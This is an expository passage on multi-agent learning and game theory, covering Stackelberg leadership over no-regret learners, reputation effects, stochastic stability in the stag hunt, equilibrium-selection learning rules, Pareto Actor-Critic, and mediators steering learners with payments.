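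Kim and colleagues also point out that one agent maximising its average reward need not lead to an equilibrium. Suppose j always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. Agent i's best choice is to defect in every round, which gives i an average of 0 and j an average of −3. In an active equilibrium, i can average at most −0.5, because j can always secure −2 by defecting. Agent i exceeds that limit here because j's update function is poor, and i has no reason to help j improve it.

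## One farsighted agent against ordinary learners

When agent i is farsighted and agent j simply learns, the usual benchmark for i is its Stackelberg value, V, the leader's payoff described earlier. With α for the strategy that i commits to, which may be random, and b for j's response, it is

V = max u_i(α, b), over all strategies α and all of j's best responses b to α.

If j has several best responses, the definition assumes that it picks the one that i likes best.

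For each of j's actions, agent i finds its best strategy among those that make that action j's best response. V is the highest of the resulting payoffs to i. In Bach or Stravinsky, i can get 2 when B is j's best response and at most 1 when S is, so V is 2.

Committing to a random strategy can pay more than committing to a single action. Schipper gives a game with rounded payoffs from a textbook model of two firms choosing how much to produce:

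| Two firms | j produces little | j produces a medium amount |
|---|---|---|
| i produces a medium amount | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| i produces a lot | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Producing a medium amount earns i more whatever j does, so the only Nash equilibrium gives each firm 13. If i commits to producing a lot, j's best response is to produce little, and i gets 15. But i only needs to produce a lot half the time for producing little to be a best response for j, and i then averages 15.5, which is V.

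### A reputation for playing Bach

Economists first studied this kind of leadership with opponents who reason about the leader instead of learning by trial and error. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) considered a long-run player who faces a series of short-run opponents, each of whom cares only about the current round. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-run player always plays the single action it would most like to commit to. Levine and Fudenberg proved that the long-run player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium has a lower bound that approaches the payoff from that commitment as its discount factor approaches 1.

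In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose i always plays B and its opponents initially see a 1% chance that i is committed to B. An opponent plays S only if it thinks i will play B with probability 2/3 or less. Each time an opponent plays S and i plays B, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of commitment by at least 3/2. After eleven such rounds the probability is at least 86%, so every later opponent plays B. Agent i therefore fails to coordinate in at most eleven rounds, and its discounted average payoff is at least 2γ¹¹, which is 0.63 at γ = 0.9, 1.79 at γ = 0.99 and 1.98 at γ = 0.999.

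Without the opponents' doubt, meeting at Stravinsky in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient i is. Manea's *Reputation* explains that if everyone knows the game for certain, a folk theorem allows a patient long-run player a wide range of equilibrium payoffs, but a small probability of committed types overturns that result. Schipper points out that ignorance can play the same role as doubt, because a learner that ignores i's payoffs can't tell whether i is better off playing B or is only behaving as if it were.

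Reputation is less useful in some other settings. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that it can be worthless even to a patient player if the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends. For example, if j might leave after a few missed concerts, the game could end before i benefits from waiting. *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* reports that facing several long-lived opponents, rather than one, can also severely restrict a patient player.

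### One rational player in a crowd

In *Learning from Personal Experience*, Ellison (1997) added a single rational player to a large population of simple learners. The learners use a version of fictitious play: they count how often their past opponents chose each action and best-respond to those frequencies. Because they learn only from their own encounters, a change in behaviour can spread through the population by contagion. Ellison found that this contagion sometimes gives the rational player a reason to act against its immediate interest. He also found that the learning process favours risk-dominant equilibria in games with two players and two actions.

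In the stag hunt, risk dominance affects how many meetings it takes to teach a learner to hunt stag. With the payoffs used so far, a hunter chooses stag only if more than three-quarters of its past partners did. A hunter that has met ten hare hunters needs 31 meetings with stag hunters before it switches. If a hare were worth 1 instead of 3, (stag, stag) would be risk-dominant, the threshold would be one-quarter, and four meetings would be enough. A rational player in a large population bears the full loss of payoff from teaching a learner and may not meet that learner again for a long time, so it relies on the learners it has taught to teach others.

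### Leading a no-regret learner

A learner's regret is the total reward its best single action would have earned against the same actions by i, minus the total it did earn. A learner is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever i does. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that i can earn an average reward as close to V as it likes against any no-regret learner by playing one fixed strategy, without knowing which algorithm j uses or watching what j does.

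In the game with two firms, suppose i produces a lot with probability 0.55, slightly more than the half it needs. Agent j then loses 0.1 on average each time it produces a medium amount instead of little. If j's regret after a million rounds is 1,000, it can have made this mistake in at most about 10,000 rounds, or 1% of the total. Agent i averages 15.45 when j produces little and 10.8 when it doesn't, so i averages at least 15.40 overall. If i lowers its probability toward one-half, it gets more from each round in which j produces little, but j loses less from each mistake and so can make more of them.

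The general proof works the same way. Agent i starts with its Stackelberg strategy and mixes in a small amount of another strategy that makes the intended response strictly better for j than any alternative. Such a strategy exists if none of j's actions is weakly dominated, meaning no other action or mixture of actions always does at least as well.

A no-regret learner can still be slow to follow. Suppose that i and j have gone to Stravinsky for 1,000 rounds, and that j plays, apart from a little randomness, whichever action would have earned it more in total so far. S is ahead by 2,000, and each round in which i plays B reduces that lead by 1, so i has to keep playing B for about 2,000 rounds before j switches. This wait grows with the number of rounds they have already spent at Stravinsky.

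### When V is also the ceiling

In a constant-sum game, where the two agents' rewards always add up to the same number, i can't average more than V against a no-regret learner. Suppose i plays heads in 60% of the rounds of matching pennies, in any order. Agent j would have averaged 0.2 by always playing tails, so a no-regret j averages at least about 0.2 and i averages at most about −0.2. The best i can do is play heads half the time, which gives it V, which is zero in this game. But i can win every round against a learner that always best-responds to i's last action, because i can predict its every move.

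In other games, i can sometimes get more than V by changing its strategy over time. Deng and colleagues show this for mean-based learners, which nearly always play an action whose total past reward is close to the highest. Several popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader and EXP3. Here is their example, with one small payoff set to 0.01:

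| Beating V | j plays left | j plays middle | j plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| i plays top | 0, 0.01 | -2, -1 | -2, 0 |
| i plays bottom | 0, -1 | -2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Agent i earns a positive reward only when it plays bottom and j plays right. If i commits to bottom more than half the time, j plays middle and i gets −2. Otherwise, i averages at most zero whatever j does, so V is zero.

Now suppose that i plays top for 5,000 rounds and bottom for the next 5,000, and that j always plays the action with the highest total so far. After the first half, the totals are 50 for left, −5,000 for middle and 0 for right. Agent j has been playing left, and i has earned nothing. Once i switches to bottom, left falls below zero within about 50 rounds. Middle is now j's best response, but its total doesn't reach zero until the end. So j plays right for about 4,950 rounds, and i earns 2 each time, for an average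 of 0.99 over all 10,000 rounds.

This plan depends on play ending after 10,000 rounds. To repeat it, i would have to make left attractive again, but each round of bottom lowers left's total by 1 and each round of top raises it by only 0.01. To keep j returning to left, i can play bottom in only about 1% of rounds, which limits i's average reward over an infinite run to about 0.02. If j stops returning to left, i's average falls back to zero or below. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward therefore gains almost nothing from this plan in this game.

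Some learners do let i repeat a profitable cycle forever. Schipper describes an experiment in which people played a two-firm game against a computer that best-responded to their last choice. When a firm produced a and its rival produced b, the price was 109 − a − b or zero, whichever was higher, and the firm earned a times the price, minus a. The best fixed output was 54, which earned 1,458 per round, but one participant earned more by repeating a cycle of four outputs.

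For example, the firm earns an average of 1,522 per round by cycling through outputs of 108, 68, 54 and 41. The first output drives the price to zero and loses the firm 108, but it makes the computer produce nothing in the next round. The firm then earns 2,720, 1,836 and 1,640 as the computer gradually increases its output.

Finding the best plan against a mean-based learner is difficult in general. Deng and colleagues treat the learner's running totals as a point in a space with one dimension for each of the learner's actions, and i's plan as a path through that space. They conjecture that the best path either has at most as many steps as the learner has actions, or repeats a pattern of at most that many steps. In 2019 they left open how to compute the best path.

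### Learners that can't be misled

In the example with left, middle and right, j has no regret by the ordinary measure, because no single action would have earned more than its total of about zero over all 10,000 rounds. But if it had played middle every time it played right, it would have earned about 4,950 more. Swap regret measures this kind of loss. It is the most a learner could have gained by choosing a separate replacement for each action and playing it every time it had played the original.

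Deng and colleagues proved that i can't average more than V against a learner j whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero. Each action j plays must be close to a best response to i's average behaviour over the rounds in which j plays it, unless those rounds are a negligible share of the total. By the definition of V, i's average reward in those rounds can't be much above V. Since this applies to each of j's actions, i's average over the whole run can't be much above V either.

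If j has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning is enough. The regret for not swapping the two actions is the sum of the regrets for not always playing the first and for not always playing the second, and a no-regret learner keeps both of those small.

Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved that if an algorithm can suffer swap regret R over T rounds, there is a game in which i earns VT + R/2 against it. They also considered learners with private information, such as a buyer who knows how much it values an item. Running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each possible value does not always limit i to V, so they defined a stronger form of regret that does. Their algorithm for keeping this regret low slows down as the number of possible values grows. With 3 actions and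 10 values, it must handle 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

None of these learners prevents i from leading. In Bach or Stravinsky, if i always chooses Bach, a no-swap-regret j still follows, because Bach is its best response.

### Two learners and one leader

The guarantee of V can fail when i faces more than one learner. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, gives an example in which two learners each choose one of two actions and earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The leader, i, has only one action, so it can't influence them. It earns 1 if they both choose the second action, loses 1 if they mismatch in one particular way, and earns 0 otherwise. The leader's V is 1 if it assumes that the learners will pick the equilibrium it prefers, but D'Andrea shows that two no-regret learners can settle forever on the other equilibrium, where the leader earns 0.

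The leader can get less than V even if V is defined more cautiously, by assuming that the learners pick the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the leader. In a second example, the leader gets 0 when the learners match, 1 when they mismatch in one way and −1 when they mismatch in the other. The leader averages 0 in every Nash equilibrium between the learners. But two no-regret learners can cycle through both matches and the mismatch that gives −1, so the leader averages −1/3.

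The cycle is a correlated equilibrium in which the learners coordinate through their shared history instead of the referee's signal. D'Andrea therefore defines a correlated Stackelberg value, which is the most a leader can secure by committing to a strategy if the learners then play the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the leader. In the second example this value is −1/3. D'Andrea proves that a leader can average nearly this much if the learners have no internal regret, meaning that none of them could have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another.

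### When the learner's payoffs are unknown

The leader in Deng and colleagues' proof has to know j's payoffs to work out which strategies make j respond as intended. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, proved that without this knowledge, no algorithm gets i close to V against every no-regret learner. They construct two games that differ only in j's payoffs. Whatever algorithm i uses, some no-regret learner keeps i below V by a fixed amount per round in one of them. This holds even if i knows that j's payoffs come from one of two tables. Agent j can hide its payoffs because a no-regret learner may make some choices that lower its own payoff, as long as the total payoff it gives up grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

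Agent i doesn't need to know j's exact payoffs. In the game with two firms, it is enough to know that j switches from producing a medium amount to producing little when i produces a lot at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that i can average V in the long run if it can estimate these switching points accurately using a share of the rounds that shrinks to zero. Agent i then commits to a strategy slightly on the safe side of the switching point.

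They give two cases in which i can do this. In the first, j has two actions and always adjusts its probabilities in the direction that would have paid more against i's last strategy. Agent i can tell from the direction of each adjustment which side of the switching point that strategy was on. If i also has two actions, it can halve the range of possible switching points with each test, so ten tests narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size. In the second case, j uses a standard gradient-based method called mirror ascent, and i knows its step sizes and the formula that keeps each update small. Agent i plays each of its own actions many times and works out j's payoffs from j's adjustments. In both cases, i has to see j's probabilities, not just its actions.

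### Two would-be leaders

If both agents in Bach or Stravinsky try to lead, each waits for the other to start learning. Economists call this a war of attrition. Suppose each agent gives in with probability c in each round and otherwise plays its favourite. If only one gives in, both go to the other agent's favourite concert from then on. If both give in at once, they go to different concerts again and the standoff continues.

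In the symmetric equilibrium, c leaves each agent indifferent between giving in and holding out. At γ = 0.9, c is about 0.09 and the agents fail to coordinate for about 5 rounds on average; at γ = 0.99, c is about 0.01 and they fail to coordinate for about 50. In both cases each agent's discounted average is slightly below 1, which is what it would get by going along with the other's favourite from the start, so the delay cancels the expected gain from leading.

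Making the agents more patient only prolongs the standoff. If both maximise average reward, a delay of any finite length doesn't lower that average, so neither has a reason to give in first. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem when they test their FURTHER algorithm against a Q-learner in this game, because the Q-learner doesn't try to lead.

### Who gains

In a two-player game, V is never lower than what the leader would get in a Nash equilibrium, but the follower may gain or lose. The table compares a Nash equilibrium of each game with the outcome when i leads:

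| Game | Nash equilibrium | Agent i leads |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, starting at hare | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, starting at Stravinsky | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Two firms | 13, 13 | 15.5, 9.5 |
| Matching pennies | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | -2, -2 | -2, -2 |

Leading helps both hunters in the stag hunt. In Bach or Stravinsky, it moves one unit of reward per round from j to i. In the game between the two firms, j loses more than i gains. Schipper proves that the incentive to teach can disappear when the players' interests coincide. If everyone strictly prefers one outcome to all others, players can reach it using some learning rules that ignore the other player's payoffs, and no player can gain by using a different rule. The result holds only if the learners never face other kinds of game.

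In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader can't get a no-regret learner to cooperate. Each time j cooperates, it earns exactly 1 less than it would have by defecting against the same action, so its regret equals the number of times it has cooperated. A no-regret j must therefore defect in almost every round, even if i plays tit-for-tat, and if i defects in return, neither agent can average more than −2 for long. The greedy Q-learner described earlier can settle into cooperation at −1 per round because its estimates include the later rewards that follow from its actions. Ordinary regret leaves those rewards out because it evaluates j's alternatives only against the actions i actually took.

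## What decides which equilibrium is reached

Most games with several equilibria also have several active equilibria, so neither definition is enough to predict which equilibrium a group of learners will reach. That depends on where they start, what mistakes they make while learning, and whether anyone tries to influence the result.

### Where the learners start

The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting points from which learning ends there. In the stag hunt, let p and q be the probabilities that i and j hunt stag. For naive gradient learners, the slope of i's expected payoff in p is 4q − 3, and the slope of j's in q is 4p − 3. If p and q both start above 3/4, both rise to 1, and if both start below 3/4, both fall to 0. If one starts above 3/4 and the other below, they initially move in opposite directions. With equal, small step sizes, the pair ends at Stag if p + q starts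 above 3/2 and at Hare if it starts below.

Stag's basin is therefore a triangle that covers one-eighth of the possible starting points. Two learners that begin by choosing at random, with p = q = 1/2, are well outside it. In Bach or Stravinsky, the boundary is p + q = 1, which gives each concert half of the starting points. (Cooijmans and colleagues use maps of such basins to compare learning rules.)

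Learning rates shift the boundary. Suppose i starts at p = 0.95 and j at q = 0.4. If they learn at the same speed, they end at Hare. If j learns four times as fast, q passes 3/4 while p is still about 0.85, and they end at Stag. The slower learner's starting point has more influence on the outcome. The extreme case is an agent that holds out, which has a learning rate of zero.

### Rare mistakes

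Once naive learners without noise reach Stag or Hare, they stay there. In 1990, Dean Foster and Peyton Young asked what happens if players keep making occasional mistakes. They called an outcome stochastically stable if it keeps a positive long-run probability as mistakes become vanishingly rare.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which more successful strategies spread and players can make mistakes in any period. They found that ongoing mistakes drastically reduce the number of equilibria that survive in the long run. In symmetric games with two actions and two strict equilibria, only the risk-dominant equilibrium survives. Young reached a similar result in the same year for players who respond to samples of past play.

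Suppose 12 hunters each play the stag hunt with all 11 others in every round. After a round, each hunter may reconsider, and those who do choose the action that would have given them the higher payoff in that round. Each hunter also has a small probability ε of switching by mistake. Hunting hare always has a payoff of 3. Hunting stag has an average payoff of 4 × 9/11 ≈ 3.27 if nine of the others hunt stag, and 4 × 8/11 ≈ 2.91 if eight do. So a hunter prefers stag only if at least nine others are hunting it.

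When everyone hunts hare, nine hunters have to switch by mistake before any of the remaining three wants to join them. When everyone hunts stag, three mistakes are enough, because each remaining stag hunter then sees only eight others. (With exactly nine stag hunters, the population can go either way, depending on who reconsiders first.)

If ε is 0.01, at least three of the 12 hunters make a mistake in the same round about once in 5,000 rounds. At least nine make a mistake in the same round about once in 5 × 10¹⁵ rounds, or about once in 150 million years at one round per second. As ε shrinks, the long-run odds of Stag against Hare fall in proportion to ε⁹/ε³ = ε⁶. The hunters spend nearly all their time hunting hare, although they would all be better off if they all hunted stag.

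If stag paid 5 instead of 4, Hare would still be selected, because leaving Hare would take seven mistakes and leaving Stag only five. Stag becomes risk-dominant only when it pays more than 6, twice as much as hare.

With more than two possible outcomes, stochastic stability depends on how many mistakes it takes to reach each outcome as well as to leave it. Suppose that leaving X takes four mistakes and leads to Y, while moving from Y to Z or from Z to Y takes three. Returning to X from either takes ten. X is the hardest to leave, but the players almost never come back to it, so only Y and Z are stochastically stable. The general method is to find, for each outcome, the tree of moves that leads to it from every other outcome with the fewest total mistakes. That total is 13 for X and 7 for each of Y and Z, and the outcomes with the lowest total are the stochastically stable ones.

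The population can also take too long to reach the predicted equilibrium for the prediction to matter. With 120 hunters instead of 12, leaving Stag takes 30 simultaneous mistakes, which happen about once in 10³² rounds at ε = 0.01. A population of that size that starts at Stag will in practice stay there, even though Hare is the only stochastically stable outcome.

### When some mistakes are likelier than others

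These counts assume that mistakes are equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved that without some such restriction, rare mistakes don't narrow down the outcomes. Any long-run distribution that is possible without mistakes can be approximated by choosing suitable small mistake rates.

For example, suppose that each of the 12 hunters makes mistakes with probability ε when fewer than nine of them hunt stag, and ε⁴ otherwise. Both rates still shrink to zero as ε does. Leaving Hare still requires nine mistakes, with a combined probability of about ε⁹. Leaving Stag requires only three, but their probability is about ε¹², so the long-run outcome is now Stag.

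Which mistakes are more likely depends on why agents make them. If agents take more care when a mistake would lose them more, mistakes will be rarer at Hare, where an agent who switches alone loses 3, than at Stag, where it loses 1. This strengthens the case for Hare. Van Damme and Weibull obtained a result of this kind in 1998 by assuming that players weigh the loss from a mistake against the effort of avoiding it. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that the result comes from the players' attention to losses rather than from the effort of control. If agents instead experiment more when their payoffs are lower, mistakes will be more common at Hare, which favours Stag.

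Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, showed that this freedom disappears in large populations if players interact only with their neighbours. For any given pattern of mistake rates, there is a population size above which only the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected. Suppose hunters stand in a ring and each plays with the two beside it. One hunter switching to hare by mistake is enough to end Stag, because each of its neighbours then has a stag hunter on only one side and prefers hare, and the change can spread around the ring. Ending Hare takes mistakes by at least half the ring, because a hunter switches to stag only if both its neighbours hunt stag. In a ring of 120 hunters, ending Stag therefore takes one mistake and ending Hare takes at least 60. Mistakes at Stag would have to be as rare as ε⁶⁰ to offset this difference, and rarer still in a larger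 ring.

### Whether the best outcome survives the noise

Kim and colleagues also rely on vanishing noise. They say that the best active equilibria are among the outcomes that remain as the noise vanishes, and illustrate this with a Venn diagram. Their uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee that the long-run distribution is a good one.

The claim can fail for a given set of update functions. If all 12 hunters always hunt stag and never update, they are in an active equilibrium and each gets 4, the highest payoff in the game. With the update rule and uniform mistakes described above, each gets only 3 in the unique long-run outcome.

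The prisoner's dilemma is another example. Two tit-for-tat agents that start by cooperating average −1 if they never make mistakes. If each has a fixed chance of a mistake, however small, then in the long run they spend a quarter of their time at each of the four joint actions and average −1.5.

The claim is more plausible if agents can choose their update functions too. The hunters could choose an update function that returns them to stag after every mistake, whatever the others are doing. Stag would then be the only outcome left as the noise vanished, and no hunter could gain by switching to another update function.

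In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents could cooperate after a round in which they chose the same action and defect after a round in which they chose differently. After a single mistake, both defect for one round and then cooperate again, so they average close to −1 when mistakes are rare. An agent that always defects against this rule alternates between 0 and −2, which also averages −1, so it gains nothing. These examples support the claim for two games but don't prove it in general.

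An agent that takes the others' update functions as given has much less choice. Suppose some of the 12 hunters are committed to stag and never make mistakes. With one committed hunter, leaving Hare takes eight mistakes by the others, and leaving Stag takes three. Stag becomes the easier outcome to reach only when seven hunters commit, because leaving Hare then takes two mistakes and leaving Stag takes three. A farsighted hunter that committed alone would earn nothing almost all the time, so its best policy is to hunt hare with everyone else. In the two-player game, one farsighted hunter is enough to make Stag the easier outcome to reach.

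### Learning rules built to select well

If the outcome depends on the update functions, a designer who controls every agent can choose functions that lead to a good equilibrium. Game theorists have built several such functions for games with a single payoff table. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extends them to stochastic games with a fixed number of stages.

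Their method runs one of these rules separately at every state and stage. In place of the payoff table, the rule uses estimates of the total reward that each agent will get from each joint action, including the rewards from later stages:

Q_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′).

Here V_i(s′) is agent i's average estimated reward from state s′ onwards, taken over all the updates so far.

At the last stage there are no later rewards, so the table is fixed and the original results for the rule apply. The averages from that stage therefore converge, and so does the table for the stage before it. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the rule behaves as if it had used the table it converges to from the start. The same argument applies to each earlier stage in turn, back to the beginning of the game.

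The proof makes two main assumptions about the rule. First, for any given payoffs and positive level of noise, the rule leads to the same long-run distribution from every starting point. Second, the probability of each move behaves like a power of ε. This allows mistakes to be counted as in the example of the 12 hunters, although a single "mistake" can now count as more or less than one.

The learning rule determines which equilibrium is reached. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action and picks each option with probability proportional to ε^(−r), where r is the reward the option would bring. In the two-player stag hunt with ε = 0.1, an agent whose partner hunts hare picks hare over stag with odds of 1,000 to 1. If its partner hunts stag, it picks stag over hare with odds of only 10 to 1. Mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, so in the long run the pair spends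 about 99% of its time with both hunting hare and 1% with both hunting stag.

Another rule, by Marden and colleagues, gives each agent a mood, either content or discontent. A content agent nearly always repeats its last action, while a discontent agent picks at random. If the joint action changes or the agent was already discontent, its next mood is content with probability ε^(1−r), where r is its latest reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

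Dividing the stag hunt's payoffs by 4 gives a reward of 1 at Stag and 0.75 at Hare. If ε is 0.01 and both agents are discontent, they are as likely to both play Stag as to both play Hare. At Stag, both become content with certainty. At Hare, each becomes content with probability 0.32, so both do with probability 0.1, and otherwise at least one keeps searching. Once both are content, they experiment equally rarely at either outcome. The pair is therefore about ten times as likely to settle at Stag as at Hare in any one attempt, and this advantage grows as ε shrinks. The rule makes agents experiment more when they earn less, so it uses the same freedom that Bergin and Lipman identified.

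| Rule used at each state | What survives as noise vanishes | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear learning | Policies that maximise the potential | The game has a potential |
| Marden and colleagues' rule | Policies with the highest total reward | Agents' rewards are interdependent |
| A related rule for pure equilibria | Equilibria with the highest total reward | The same, and a pure equilibrium exists |

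A potential is a single function that changes by the same amount as an agent's own reward whenever that agent alone changes its action. In the stag hunt, the potential is highest at Hare. Interdependence means, roughly, that every group of agents can be affected by what the others do. These conditions must hold at every state and stage for the estimated total rewards.

The outcome with the highest total reward need not be an equilibrium, as with mutual cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Marden and colleagues' rule therefore leads agents to cooperate in this game if they all follow it, but an agent that cares only about its own reward has a reason to use a different rule.

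Zhang, Zardini and colleagues tested two of the rules in a two-stage stag hunt, keeping the rest of the method the same. Each player received 3.75 only if both hunted stag in both stages, and 1 if both hunted hare. In 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning concentrated on Hare, while the rule from Marden and colleagues concentrated on Stag.

The guarantees apply only in the long run, and Zhang, Zardini and colleagues give no rate of convergence. They acknowledge that the sample-based version still needs too much data to be practical. Each agent also has to observe the others' actions and store a value for every joint action, which comes to about a million values per state for ten agents with four actions each.

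### Assuming the best of others

In a no-conflict game, the same outcomes are best for every agent, so it is clear which equilibrium is best. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) presents an algorithm for these games in which each agent assumes that the others will do whatever is best for that agent.

In the stag hunt, naive learners that start with random policies drift towards hare. Pareto Actor-Critic instead values each action at its highest possible payoff, which is 4 for stag and 3 for hare, regardless of what the partner has been doing. Both agents then learn to hunt stag.

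In larger games, a neural network estimates the reward from each joint action, and the algorithm takes the maximum over the other agents' actions. Training requires every agent's observations and actions, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. These optimistic estimates can become too high. Christianos and colleagues reduced the problem by adding up the rewards agents actually received over several steps and using an optimistic estimate only for the rest. In one task, using actual rewards from only one step gave much worse results than using 2, 5 or 10 steps.

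The Climbing game, in which both agents receive the same reward, shows what the algorithm has to overcome:

| Climbing game | j plays A | j plays B | j plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| i plays A | 11 | -30 | 0 |
| i plays B | -30 | 7 | 0 |
| i plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If j picks at random, i earns an average of −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C, so a naive i learns to play C. The optimistic values of A, B and C are 11, 7 and 6, which favour A.

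Christianos and colleagues compared Pareto Actor-Critic with seven other algorithms, using five training runs each. It was the only one to reach a best equilibrium in all three of their larger matrix games. In a task where two agents had to push a boulder together and lost reward for pushing alone, it earned more than any of the others, although its returns were negative for the first half of training. In a foraging task with a penalty of 0.6 for each failed attempt, only Pareto Actor-Critic and a variant of it earned much more than zero with two agents. With three agents, Pareto Actor-Critic came close to the maximum of 1, while the variant and one of the older algorithms reached about 0.6.

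The variant handles larger groups by adding up values for single agents and pairs instead of considering every joint action. It ran with up to nine agents, but it failed to find the best equilibrium in a three-agent Climbing game. Christianos and colleagues suggest it failed because values for pairs can't represent a reward that requires three agents to cooperate. They also point out that in large groups, the agents may never find the few joint actions that succeed.

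Optimism fails when agents' interests conflict. In Bach or Stravinsky, each optimistic agent would value its own favourite concert at 2 and the other at 1, so they would go to different concerts and earn nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each would assume that the other cooperates. Defecting would then be worth 0 and cooperating −1, so both would defect.

### Paying learners to change

A designer who can't choose the agents' learning rules may still be able to pay the agents. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) considers a mediator that watches no-regret learners play and adds non-negative payments to their rewards. The mediator aims to get the learners to spend nearly all their time at a chosen equilibrium while the average payment per round shrinks to zero.

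In the stag hunt, the mediator can promise 4 to any hunter that hunts stag while its partner hunts hare. Hunting stag then always earns 4 and hunting hare always earns 3, so a hunter's regret equals the number of times it has hunted hare. If each hunter's regret after a million rounds is 1,000, each has hunted hare 1,000 times. The mediator has therefore paid each hunter at most 4,000, or 0.004 per round, and it pays nothing in rounds when both hunt stag.

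The same idea works for any equilibrium in which players don't randomize, in any game with a single payoff table. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the mediator promises each player a payment of 1 for playing its part when someone else doesn't, plus a small bonus α whenever it plays its part. The bonus is necessary because some equilibria leave a player indifferent between its part and another action. With both payments, a player's part is better than every alternative by at least α, whatever the others do.

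A larger α moves the players to the equilibrium faster but requires larger payments once they are there. If regret grows like √T over T rounds, the best balance is for α to shrink like T^(−1/4). The average payment and the average distance from the equilibrium shrink at the same rate, so making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The upper bound on total payments still grows, like T^(3/4).

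Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough to steer every group of no-regret learners. Suppose the learners are at the worse of two equilibria and the mediator can spend at most 10 in total. Each round, the learners see the payments on offer and stay where they are if that is still an equilibrium with those payments, which gives them no regret. If it isn't, some joint action must carry a total payment of more than 1/2, and they play that one. This can happen at most 20 times before the money runs out, and afterwards they stay at the worse equilibrium for good. They still count as no-regret learners, because the total regret from those rounds is bounded and so its average per round goes to zero as the run gets longer.

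Steering is harder in games with several moves if the mediator sees only what happened and not what the players would have done in situations that did not arise. Zhang, Farina and colleagues describe a stag hunt with n hunters in which a joint hunt ends as soon as one of them chooses hare, so the mediator never learns what the later hunters had planned. The mediator could pay each hunter for choosing stag when tested alone, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched to stag. The only other useful moment to pay occurs with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), so the payment has to be large, and no fixed limit on payments per round is enough for every n. If the limit can grow like T^(1/8), steering is possible, but the average payment falls only like T^(−1/8).

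Payments alone also can't steer players to some equilibria that require them to randomize. For those, the mediator has to recommend actions as well, much like the referee in a correlated equilibrium.

### Paying learners whose rule is uncertain

The result about fixed budgets relies on learners that can respond to payments in the least helpful way their regret allows. Naive gradient learners are more predictable. Suppose both hunters are at Hare, with step sizes of 0.05, and the mediator pays each a bonus of 4 whenever it hunts stag. Their slopes become 4p + 1, and after eight updates each hunts stag with probability 0.825. That is inside Stag's basin, so the mediator can stop paying and the hunters will go the rest of the way alone. It has spent about 8.5 on each of them. (If they keep making mistakes, the payments may eventually have to start again.)

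Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, studied learners of this type, whose next policies depend only on their current policies and rewards. The mediator has a finite list of possible update rules, one of which is correct, and can simulate them all. But it gets only one attempt with the real agents, over a fixed number of updates T. It chooses a strategy that maximises

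β × (value of the agents' final policies) − (total payments),

averaged over the rules on the list. The number β sets how much the outcome matters compared with the cost. The strategy can respond to everything the agents have done so far, which lets the mediator work out their rule while it steers them.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for a common family of gradient learners, the mediator has a strategy that brings the agents as close as desired to the best final policies if the agents start with a positive probability for every action and both T and the maximum payment are large enough. A mediator that doesn't know the agents' learning rule can still succeed if it can identify the rule early enough to leave time for steering.

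They tested this in a stag hunt that paid 5 each for stag and 2 each for hare, with 500 updates and learners whose average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0:

| Mediator's strategy | Slow learners: success, cost | Fast learners: success, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99%, 10.6 | 100%, 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13%, 7.6 | 100%, 5.6 |
| Adjusts to what it observes | 87%, 10.5 | 99%, 6.1 |

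A mediator that wrongly assumes the agents learn fast pays too little and usually fails. If it wrongly assumes they learn slowly, it succeeds but pays almost 50% more than necessary. The third strategy keeps a running probability for each rule and largely avoids both problems.

This becomes impractical when the list is long. In another experiment, ten agents each had one of three types, which gave 59,049 combinations. The mediator spent the first 30 updates on payments chosen to reveal the types, then steered as if its best guess were correct. It identified the types almost perfectly in that time, while random payments needed more than 300 updates to do the same. The agents' final policies were about as close to the target as they were with a mediator that knew the types from the start.

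### What each approach needs

The approaches differ mainly in how much of the situation someone has to control:

| Approach | What it has to know | What it has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule at every state | Joint actions, states and rewards | Every agent's learning rule |
| Pareto Actor-Critic | That the agents' interests don't conflict | Every agent's training |
| Paying no-regret learners | The game, the target and a limit on regret | Payments without a fixed total limit |
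| Paying Markovian learners | The game, the agents' behaviour and a list of possible rules | Payments over one run |
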